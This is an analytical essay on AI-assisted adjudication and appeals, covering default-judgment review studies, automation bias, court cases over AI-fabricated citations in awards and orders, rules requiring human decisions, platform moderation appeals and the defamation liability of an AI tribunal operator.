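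Courts often lack time. In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts file thousands of lawsuits, most defendants never respond, and court lawyers check whether the company has proved enough for a default judgment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimated that these lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each case. The files average 55 pages, so a lawyer who read everything in that time would have to read about 14 pages a minute while checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

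The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. No AI was involved in these cases, and the realistic alternative to a model in courts like this one is a tired human.

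Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant checks each requirement, recommends an answer, and highlights the passages in the file that support it. In an experiment with 66 law students, half of the reviews used the assistant. The table gives the share of correct answers on four of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
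| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Judgment requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant made the students 25.9% faster and clearly more accurate, raising their average across all seven requirements from about 88% to 94%. But the assistant averaged about 93% on its own, so human review added roughly one percentage point, which Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

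The students reviewed the cases under favourable conditions. They had up to ten minutes per case, a checklist, and a highlighted passage supporting every recommendation. The questions were also narrow, and confirming a date on page 31 is much easier than deciding whether a draft award has given an engineer's report too much weight.

### How drafts influence the people who check them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice when one's own judgment would have been better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, counts it only when the expert's unaided answer was right, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's final answer was wrong too. In a related experiment from 2024, Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, but 7% of the assisted assessments met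 this definition.

A draft can also pull a reviewer part of the way. *Stuck on Suggestions* measures this anchoring effect with a formula that works equally well for an arbitrator who has to put a price on roof repairs. If *b* is her own estimate, *d* the figure in the draft and *f* her final figure, then

pull of the draft = |f − b| ÷ (|f − d| + |f − b|)

If a reviewer would have awarded $10,000 on her own, the draft award is $20,000, and she awards $16,000, the pull is 6,000 ÷ (4,000 + 6,000), or 0.6. It would be 0 if she ignored the draft and 1 if she adopted it. A strong pull is not a fault when the draft is right, so the informative cases are those where the draft is known to be wrong. The operator also has to record the reviewer's own estimate before she sees the draft, which an ordinary review process does not do.

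People don't always defer to machines. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found that they followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made the participants wary of algorithms.

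There is much more evidence about judges who receive a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews these studies and concludes that the tools have so far helped less than their supporters hoped and done less harm than their critics feared. Judges do override the tools. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in one American city and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, and most of these judges' departures were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm didn't have.

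How often reviewers change a draft shows little about how well they review. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 awards, and 100 of them reach the wrong result. One arbitrator corrects 60 of the wrong drafts and mistakenly reverses 18 of the 900 correct ones. She has changed 78 drafts, or 7.8%, and 58 of the final awards are wrong. A second arbitrator reverses the same number of drafts at random. About 8 of those were wrong and 70 were right, so about 162 of the final awards are wrong.

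*Grounded but Not Immune* recommends counting both harmful and helpful changes of verdict before deploying an AI judge, and human reviewers could be tested the same way. An operator could take old disputes with known outcomes, plant errors in some of the draft awards, and record how many errors its arbitrators catch and how many sound drafts they make worse. This would test the American Arbitration Association's human sign-off better than counting the awards its arbitrators have edited.

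### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

The first American case about an arbitrator's alleged use of AI began with a consumer complaint. John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve's online store. He claimed that Valve's monopoly had raised prices, and that the company had sold him a defective game and refused a refund. Steam's terms required arbitration, and the American Arbitration Association appointed Michael Saydah as arbitrator. This was a conventional arbitration, unconnected to the association's later AI service.

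Saydah heard the case alongside 22 other customers' cases over ten days in December 2024. The hearing produced a 2,000-page transcript. The lawyers filed their last brief on 23 December, and Saydah ruled for Valve 15 days later, on 7 January.

In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator, Saydah, had combined the cases without LaPaglia's consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and "outsourced his adjudicative role to Artificial Intelligence". LaPaglia argued that a contract promising "a neutral arbitrator" and a written statement of reasons required a human to do the work himself.

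The evidence for the AI claim was circumstantial. According to LaPaglia's lawyers, Saydah had told them during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article for an aviation club. He had also said that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galapagos, and the award came out on the day he was due to leave. The award contained uncited statements that neither side had made, including one that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, was succeeding with "horror elements". It didn't address the defective game. A law clerk pasted the Roblox paragraph into ChatGPT and asked who had written it, and the reply was that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI.

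ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence that AI wrote the award, because people also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs. Valve replied that the clerk's query was the only purported evidence, according to *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Valve added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own lawyer in the arbitration for submitting citations that AI had made up. The petition also attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that doesn't contain it. Saydah was not a party to the lawsuit and did not immediately respond to questions, according to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI*.

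The unsourced facts are better evidence of an unfair process than of AI authorship. If they came from outside the record, Valve's customers had no chance to answer them, and that would be equally unfair if Saydah had found them himself on a website. The missing warranty claim is a similar problem. A party can complain about both without proving who or what wrote the award.

In December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition without deciding any of this. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts the power to hear such a petition. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains that LaPaglia's petition raised no question of federal law and that the sum in dispute didn't reach the $75,000 required for a case between citizens of different states. The dismissal left open whether an American arbitrator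 may let ChatGPT decide a case.

### Rulings that courts have undone

The Quebec Superior Court answered a version of this question four months later. A care provider claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the provider had given notice too late. He relied on an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The court inferred that he had delegated the decision to AI and set the award aside. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award written by AI before.

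Jeanniot gave Global Arbitration Review a different account, which Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he didn't check. If this is true, he delegated less than the court supposed, but the authorities in the award still weren't the reasons for his decision, because he added them afterwards.

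The court set the award aside, but not because the result was wrong. It noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a real case. But another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way, so a closer look at the law might have changed Jeanniot's mind. The court also said that a few false references, or minor use of AI, would not always invalidate an award. It accepted that arbitrators may use clerks and research assistants, as long as the arbitrators remain responsible for the reasoning. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* draws the line where someone or something else takes over the reasoning and writing.

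Courts elsewhere might have let the award stand. Under English law, as Mayer Brown explains, the losing side must show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award in the United States.

Judges have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, quoted phrases that aren't in the law, and cited statements by four people who may not exist. Wingate later said that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and that the draft had skipped his chambers' normal review. The corrected order still cited a case that doesn't exist.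 *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeal court lifted the later injunction and ordered the case moved to another judge. The court imposed no penalty. India's Supreme Court used stronger language, calling a trial court's reliance on AI-generated judgments "misconduct", as A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* reports.

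In Mississippi, the state's lawyers reported the errors within two days of the order. In Quebec, the losing parties found the false authorities. In both cases, the people with the most to lose did the review that the person who signed the ruling should have done, and they could do so only because the ruling gave reasons they could check.

That method will work less well as models make up fewer citations. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious mistakes. A well-sourced award that the arbitrator never read would look the same as one she had carefully checked. To tell them apart, the parties would need the draft, the edits and a record of the time she spent.

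Even without AI, decision-makers can avoid deciding a case themselves. Lim, D'Costa and Campbell report in *Arbitration* that Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an arbitral award after the tribunal had copied almost half of it from earlier awards. A party involved in all the disputes noticed the copying. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, from Administrative Law Matters, argues that a conscientious official could use an AI model to write clearer reasons than she could alone, but a lazy one may let it make the decision.

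### Rules that require a human decision

Most official guidance allows AI to assist with decisions but forbids it to make them. The rules differ more in whom they cover and whether anyone must disclose using AI.

| Rule | Whom or what it covers | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines (2024) | Canadian judges | No delegation of a decision to an assistant or a computer program |
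| Judicial guidance for England and Wales | Judges and their staff | Personal responsibility for whatever a judge issues, but no general duty to disclose AI use |
| UNESCO's guidelines for courts (2025) | Courts anywhere, without binding force | AI may support a judge's reasoning but not replace it |
| American Arbitration Association's guidance | Arbitrators and lawyers in its cases | Independent judgment, checking of AI output, and disclosure to the parties |
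| EU AI Act | AI systems that help courts, or private bodies whose decisions have legal effect, to apply law to facts | Oversight by people who can override the system |
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation | Automated decisions about individuals with legal or similarly significant effects | A right to human intervention, even where the law permits the automated decision |

Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, similarly advises arbitrators to keep the reasoning and final wording their own, verify every fact, and disclose any AI tool that materially helped with the draft. Disclosure is the most useful to the parties because it lets them object before the award. English judges don't have to disclose AI use, on the view that they needn't describe their preparatory work either.

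The EU AI Act comes closest to defining real review. The people who oversee a high-risk system must understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to disregard or reverse its output. Systems that only do preparatory work, such as transcribing a hearing, can be exempt. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027.

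Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an operator might try to escape it by having somebody click "approve". European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automatic score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it, even though the lender formally made the final choice. By the same reasoning, a model's draft could be the real decision if the person who signs it almost never changes anything. The article has exceptions, including explicit consent, and it protects only individuals, so two construction companies could not rely on it.

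In January 2026 California's Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, the practice LaPaglia complained of. Horton warned that a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration's basic features. A ban would also prevent two businesses from choosing an AI arbitrator that both had tested and wanted. The Quebec judgment leaves more room for that choice, because it rests partly on the parties' right to the arbitrator they selected, who in that case was a person.

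## Appeal, correction and liability

The care provider in Quebec lost its arbitration in an award that cited nonexistent court decisions, and it could get the award set aside only because a court had the power to review it. An appeal is a review by a different decision-maker who can change the ruling. In a reconsideration, whoever made the ruling looks at it again, as Judge Wingate did when he replaced his faulty order in Mississippi. A correction changes what the public record shows. *The New York Times* corrected its sentence about Kai Spears within days, without a tribunal. An appeal court can reverse a libel verdict while hundreds of articles about the original verdict stay online.

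Courts often use reconsideration. Steptoe's *Beyond the Verdict* notes that the motions American lawyers file after a trial often go to the judge who presided over it. This is a quick way to fix a slip, such as a wrongly added sum, but a poor way to review the judge's own conduct. In 2022, while a jury was considering Sarah Palin's libel claim against *The New York Times*, Judge Jed Rakoff announced that he would rule for the newspaper, and some jurors saw the news in phone notifications. Rakoff refused Palin a new trial. An appeal court granted one, partly because of those notifications, as the Columbia Journalism Review recounts. At the retrial in 2025, the jury reached its verdict without seeing any such notifications, and Palin lost again.

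### Why a second run is not an appeal

An operator can run a disputed case through its model again at almost no cost, but offering this as an appeal can leave most errors in place. Suppose a service has made 1,000 rulings, of which 100 are wrong. In 80 of those, something in the file misleads the model, which returns the wrong verdict in 95% of runs. In the other 20, the model is equally likely to rule either way and happened to rule wrongly. If the losing parties in all 100 cases ask for a rerun, about 4 in the first group and 10 in the second will get the right verdict. But the service will also have about 20 evenly balanced cases that the model happened to decide correctly. If the losing parties in those cases ask for reruns too, about 10 correct rulings will become wrong, so the total number of errors will fall by only about four.

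Most of the remaining errors come from the file or from the way the model reads it, and running the model again changes neither. A model from another developer would catch some of them, although leading models make many of the same mistakes. A reviewer can do more if given the losing party's account of what went wrong and the power to request missing documents. The reviewer could be another AI system if tests showed that it caught errors the first one made.

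In human tribunals, an appeal is usually heard by different people from those who made the original decision. At ACAT, the civil and administrative tribunal in Canberra, members cannot hear appeals against their own decisions. The members hearing an appeal usually review all or part of the original decision, but in some cases they rehear the whole dispute and may consider new evidence.

### Grounds of appeal

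Courts offer the fullest appeals, but appeal judges rarely reconsider the facts. The Government of Ontario's *Appeals in Divisional Court* tells litigants that an appeal is not a rehearing, that they must identify an error serious enough to change the decision, and that they can bring new evidence only in very limited circumstances. American appeal courts accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are "clearly erroneous", partly because only the trial judge watched the witnesses.

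That reason doesn't apply to an AI ruling based on documents, because a reviewer can read exactly what the model processed. American courts also defer to trial judges on findings based on documents, partly because those judges have long experience of deciding facts and partly to avoid doing the work twice. An operator could claim the same deference for its model only if it had test results in place of that experience. Without them, the reviewer should decide the facts afresh.

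The losing party in an arbitration normally has three months to ask an American court to set the award aside, and the court won't do so merely because the arbitrator got the facts wrong. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the parties can't expand the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for setting aside an award by contract, but they can agree to a second arbitration. Since 2013 the American Arbitration Association has offered an optional appeal to a new panel, which can correct serious errors of law and clearly erroneous findings of fact. For a roofing subcontractor with $40,000 at stake, a panel might cost more than it is worth. A cheaper option for AI-drafted awards would be a second arbitrator who decides the case from the same documents without first seeing the draft.

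IPSO's review is narrower still. Either side has 14 days to complain to an independent reviewer that the process was substantially flawed. If the reviewer agrees, the case goes back to the complaints committee that made the original decision. A newspaper cannot appeal on the ground that the committee misread its article.

A reporter who thinks Objection's models misread a document would appeal on the ground of an error in reasoning. Objection's *Judgments & Appeals* requires evidence of a specific error, not just disagreement with the conclusion. Its *Can I appeal an outcome?* page mentions three grounds but lists only two, omitting this one. Neither page says who decides an appeal, and Objection's *The Appeals Process* doesn't either. Elsewhere, Objection said that humans review "procedural correctness" and resolve edge cases, which could mean that a person hears every appeal or that the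 same jury of models usually runs again.

The company also warned that an appeal "is not a re-hearing", much as Ontario does, but a litigant in Ontario has already had a hearing. A reporter who missed Objection's email for a day could lose by default and then have to find new evidence or a procedural fault before anyone considered her side.

### Complaints against platforms in the European Union

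Article 20 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes or demotes their post, suspends their account, or refuses to act on a post they reported. The platform must reverse a decision that its own rules don't support, explain its answer, and tell the user about outside bodies that can review it, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The company is still reviewing its own decision, even if a different employee handles the complaint.

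Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording leaves room for staff to supervise a system at a high level without examining every complaint, and that requiring them to examine each one could take an enormous amount of labour.

The investment would be large but perhaps reasonable. The European Commission counted 165 million decisions that users had challenged through platforms' internal systems, in a review that *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) dates to 17 February 2026. Spending two minutes on each would take 5.5 million hours, or roughly 1,600 people working full time for two years, across all the platforms together. Two minutes may be enough to decide whether a photograph shows nudity, but deciding whether a doctor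 forged vaccination records would take longer, so a sensible system would give most of its staff's time to complaints that dispute facts.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, largely at the platform's expense. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a complex case. Platforms must engage in good faith, but the decisions aren't binding, as the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, repeated in *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026). Nine of these bodies now belong to a common network, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* (2026).

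Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It issued 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 7,378 of these, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Most of those users wanted a suspended account back. They won formally, but many then wrote to the centre in frustration. The centre still doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

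Unlike the reporters whom Objection threatened with default judgments, platforms have a legal duty to engage with the dispute bodies.

### What overturn rates measure

When Appeals Centre Europe did see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 1,714 cases and agreed in 1,193, an overturn rate of 59%. The rate was 63% for posts that a platform had left up and 52% for posts it had removed. For suspended accounts, the rate was 35%, based on fewer than 150 decisions. The centre upheld all 12 misinformation removals it reviewed, but 12 cases are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the centre was judging whether the posts broke the platform's policy, not investigating the facts itself.

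Almost half of the reviewed cases, 1,433, concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 70% of these cases. Without them, its overall overturn rate falls from 59% to 48%. A campaign group that files a few hundred well-chosen complaints can therefore raise the overall rate without any change in how the platforms behave.

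The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds, reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts and can bind the company. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, about 90% of which overturned Meta's original decision. Some of these reversals were certain in advance, because the Board issues a "summary" decision when Meta has already changed its mind after the Board selected the case (Oversight Board, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*). Meta's most recent summary, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), counts the 326 recommendations the company had answered by the end of 2025, but does not report how often the Board overturned Meta's decisions.

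| Who reviewed the decisions | Period | Decisions | Overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms themselves, in the EU | Two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| EU dispute bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including defaults | The same | 10,285 | 88% |
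| Oversight Board | 2023 | Just over 50 | About 90% |

None of these percentages is the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong, because people don't appeal at random. If *e* is the share of rulings that are wrong, *p* is the chance that the loser appeals a wrong ruling, and *q* is the chance that the loser appeals a correct one, then a reviewer who never errs will have

overturn rate = ep ÷ [ep + (1 − e)q]

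Suppose two AI tribunals have each made 10,000 rulings, and every appeal is decided correctly. The first tribunal is wrong in 500 cases (5%). It notifies everyone properly, so 200 of the 500 people it wronged appeal, along with 95 who were rightly ruled against. Its overturn rate is 200 ÷ 295, or 68%. The second is wrong in 3,000 cases (30%), but its notices often fail to arrive. Only 90 of the people it wronged appeal, along with 70 who were rightly ruled against, so its overturn rate is 90 ÷ 160, or 56%. The second tribunal looks better on this measure although it makes six times as many errors.

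Successful appeals give a minimum number of errors. Assuming the reviewer was right, the second tribunal made at least 90 errors in 10,000 rulings. To estimate the total, an operator has to draw rulings at random, including those nobody appealed, and have someone else investigate them. If 20 out of 400 are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points.

### What a ruling does to the loser

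An error matters more when it is hard to undo, and the available remedies differ greatly in this respect.

| Remedy | Effect on the loser | What undoing it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damages | Loss of money | Repayment with interest |
| Published correction | Embarrassment over one statement | A second correction, which fewer people may read |
| Removal of a post | Loss of audience | Restoring the post, perhaps after the subject has stopped being news |
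| Label on a post | Doubt about one claim | Removing the label from every copy |
| Personal score | Doubt about everything the person publishes | Recalculating the score and any later ruling that used it |

Labels and removals are particularly hard to undo when content has been copied. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, someone altered a photograph of the scene to make the Secret Service agents appear to be smiling. Fact-checkers correctly labelled the fake. Meta (2024) explained that its software, which extends such labels to near-identical images, then labelled the genuine photograph too. Instagram lets users ask either the fact-checker or Meta to review some false ratings, but this helps only users who notice a label and ask for a review.

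Meta's software deleted a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man whenever anyone posted it, because the cartoon was in the company's image-matching database. The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups* reports that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board took up the case, so the software went on deleting it. An AI tribunal could likewise keep making the same error if one verdict were reversed but the faulty instruction stayed in its system prompt. A successful appeal should therefore trigger a search for other rulings with the same fault.

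Objection's Fire Blanket tool posted warnings on X that a challenged claim was "under investigation" before the tribunal had ruled on it. The warning was true as soon as the complainant had paid, however weak the complaint, but readers could reasonably have thought that someone independent had found grounds to doubt the claim.

The number of "counter-posts" also depended on the fee. Objection's $5,000 package included 50 every 24 hours until a day after the ruling, which would allow 700 before the verdict in a two-week case. The $15,000 package included 200 a day for 30 days after the ruling, or 6,000 in all. The price list did not make the posts conditional on who won, although it would make little sense to keep posting against an article that the tribunal had upheld.

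Urgency can justify a warning before a decision, as with the false polling station address, but Sackler's complaint about an old article wasn't urgent. To tell readers about a pending case, Objection could have put one neutral notice on its own site, with the author's reply beside it. The company saw the danger of presenting an unsettled matter as settled, since it promised to mark a verdict "in course of appeal" as soon as someone challenged it.

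Objection's *Honor Index* describes a score from 0 to 1,000 that rises when an author wins and falls when she loses. The score is supposed to reflect long-term accuracy, sourcing and good faith, and the company displayed it on the author's public profile. Oligarch Watch reported in April 2026 that no real journalist had yet received a public grade.

Objection would have scored journalists only on work that somebody paid to challenge, which is not a fair sample for measuring accuracy. The index would partly have reflected how often a journalist's work upset rich people. If an investigative reporter faces 20 complaints over articles that are all true, and the tribunal wrongly rules against 10% of true articles, she can expect to lose two cases, and her chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A careless restaurant critic would keep a clean record if nobody challenged him.

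The company told journalists that one error wouldn't destroy their credibility but that a pattern would show. But when complaints are selected in this way, the tribunal's own errors can produce the pattern. A low score could also limit a journalist's ability to defend herself, because Objection could restrict someone's future participation for "weak sourcing", among other reasons. And if the panel considered past credibility, as the company's glossary suggested, a successful appeal against one verdict would cast doubt on every later verdict that had relied on the lower score. Objection's pages on appeals don't mention reopening those cases.

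**Press council corrections.** The Editors' Code requires newspapers to correct significant inaccuracies "promptly and with due prominence", and to apologise where appropriate. The press regulator IPSO can control a correction's wording and position, which prevents a newspaper from correcting a false front-page story in two lines near the back. In 2016 it found *The Sun*'s front-page headline "Queen Backs Brexit" misleading because the article beneath it didn't support the claim. The paper had to print the ruling on page 2 and refer to it on the front page. Its editor, Tony Gallagher, complied but said publicly that he didn't accept he had made a mistake.

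A published correction is aimed at roughly the people who saw the error. It concerns one headline, and the newspaper that published the error is responsible for it. It doesn't give anyone a score that follows them to their next job. But many readers never see a correction, and someone who has lost work because of a false story may need money. IPSO's complaints committee can't award compensation, so that person would have to go to arbitration or sue.

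A press council can decide that a newspaper's offer of a correction is sufficient, but Objection's *Objector FAQ* left that decision to the complainant. An author who has made an accurate correction in the right place should be able to ask the tribunal to close the case.

Account bans need particular care because, like a personal score, they affect more than one statement. The Oversight Board raised due process concerns in its first ruling on bans, in 2026. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board called for more consistency and a fair appeals process.

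### Who answers for a wrong ruling

A person who loses because of a judge's mistake can usually appeal but can't sue the judge. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and nobody notified the girl, who believed that surgeons were removing her appendix. She discovered the truth after she married and couldn't become pregnant. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled five to three that she couldn't sue Stump, because approving the petition was a judicial act.

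This harsh rule is justified on the ground that every case has a loser, and a judge who feared being sued by each one would favour whoever seemed most likely to sue. In another case that year, the Supreme Court added that courts have other protections against misconduct, including judges' insulation from political pressure, argument by both sides, and the correction of errors on appeal. Stump's case shows how badly immunity works without those protections.

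American courts extend immunity to arbitrators, who do a judge's work at both parties' request, and generally to the institutions that appoint them. English law protects arbitrators too, unless they act in bad faith. A human arbitrator who signs a model's draft would probably have the same protection. It is much less clear whether the company that supplied the model would be protected, because a supplier of faulty software doesn't normally escape liability by selling to somebody who is immune.

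A private tribunal that judges people without their consent has a weak claim to immunity. Objection had no public appointment, no agreement with most authors, and no clearly independent appeal. Someone it wrongly condemned could therefore try to sue for defamation, which generally requires a false factual statement that reaches other people and damages the claimant's reputation. In the United States the claimant must also show fault. A public figure must meet this requirement by showing that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court left that rule in place in 2026 when it declined to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, as Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *actual malice*.

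Suits over false statements by AI systems have had mixed results. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong, the journalist hadn't believed the answer, and Walters couldn't show fault or any harm to his reputation. Also in 2025, a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, sued Google because its AI search summary had wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the firm. Wolf River said it had lost customers as a result. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop spreading a false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact, which Grok had posted publicly from its own account on X.

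Objection would have struggled to use the defence that worked for OpenAI, because Objection published its verdicts to everyone, promoted them as the product of a rigorous process, and wanted people to believe them. It also contacted authors before publishing. If a reporter had replied with a document proving her article true, and Objection had published a "false" verdict anyway, that exchange would have been good evidence of recklessness.

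The company's best defence would be that a verdict is an opinion. In 2021 a Delaware judge dismissed Candace Owens's suit against two fact-checkers who had rated some of her Facebook posts about Covid-19 as false, holding that she hadn't identified a false statement of fact in their articles. The fact-checkers had set out the evidence for their conclusions. The company could make a similar argument if its AI tribunal publishes its whole file, although an opinion that implies false facts can still be defamatory in American law.

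The wording of the verdict would matter a good deal because it determines what the company has to defend. If the verdict is "This article is false", the company would have to defend a claim about the article. "Three of five models rated this sentence false on the attached documents" is a claim about the vote, and it is true if the models voted that way.

The English defence of honest opinion raises a problem peculiar to AI. The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion, and if nobody at the company had read the file, it is hard to see who held it. Fire Blanket's warnings might also have been risky in England, where a statement can be defamatory even if it suggests only that there are grounds to investigate someone.

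The operator couldn't easily pass the blame to its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. It also wouldn't help Objection to say that it was only repeating what other companies' models had written. When The Intercept asked why Objection was pursuing Hannah Broughton over a story she had summarised from another outlet, D'Souza replied that "Repetition is not a defense to defamation in law."

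American law protects websites from most liability for what other people post. If a journalist sued over Fire Blanket's warnings, this protection would probably cover X but not Objection, which wrote them.

Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing. Spears waited about three years for his verdict, and a freelancer who loses a $500 commission because of a low score can't recover enough to pay a libel lawyer. For most people in that position, the operator's own appeal process is the only affordable remedy, so it matters that Objection never said who would decide appeals.
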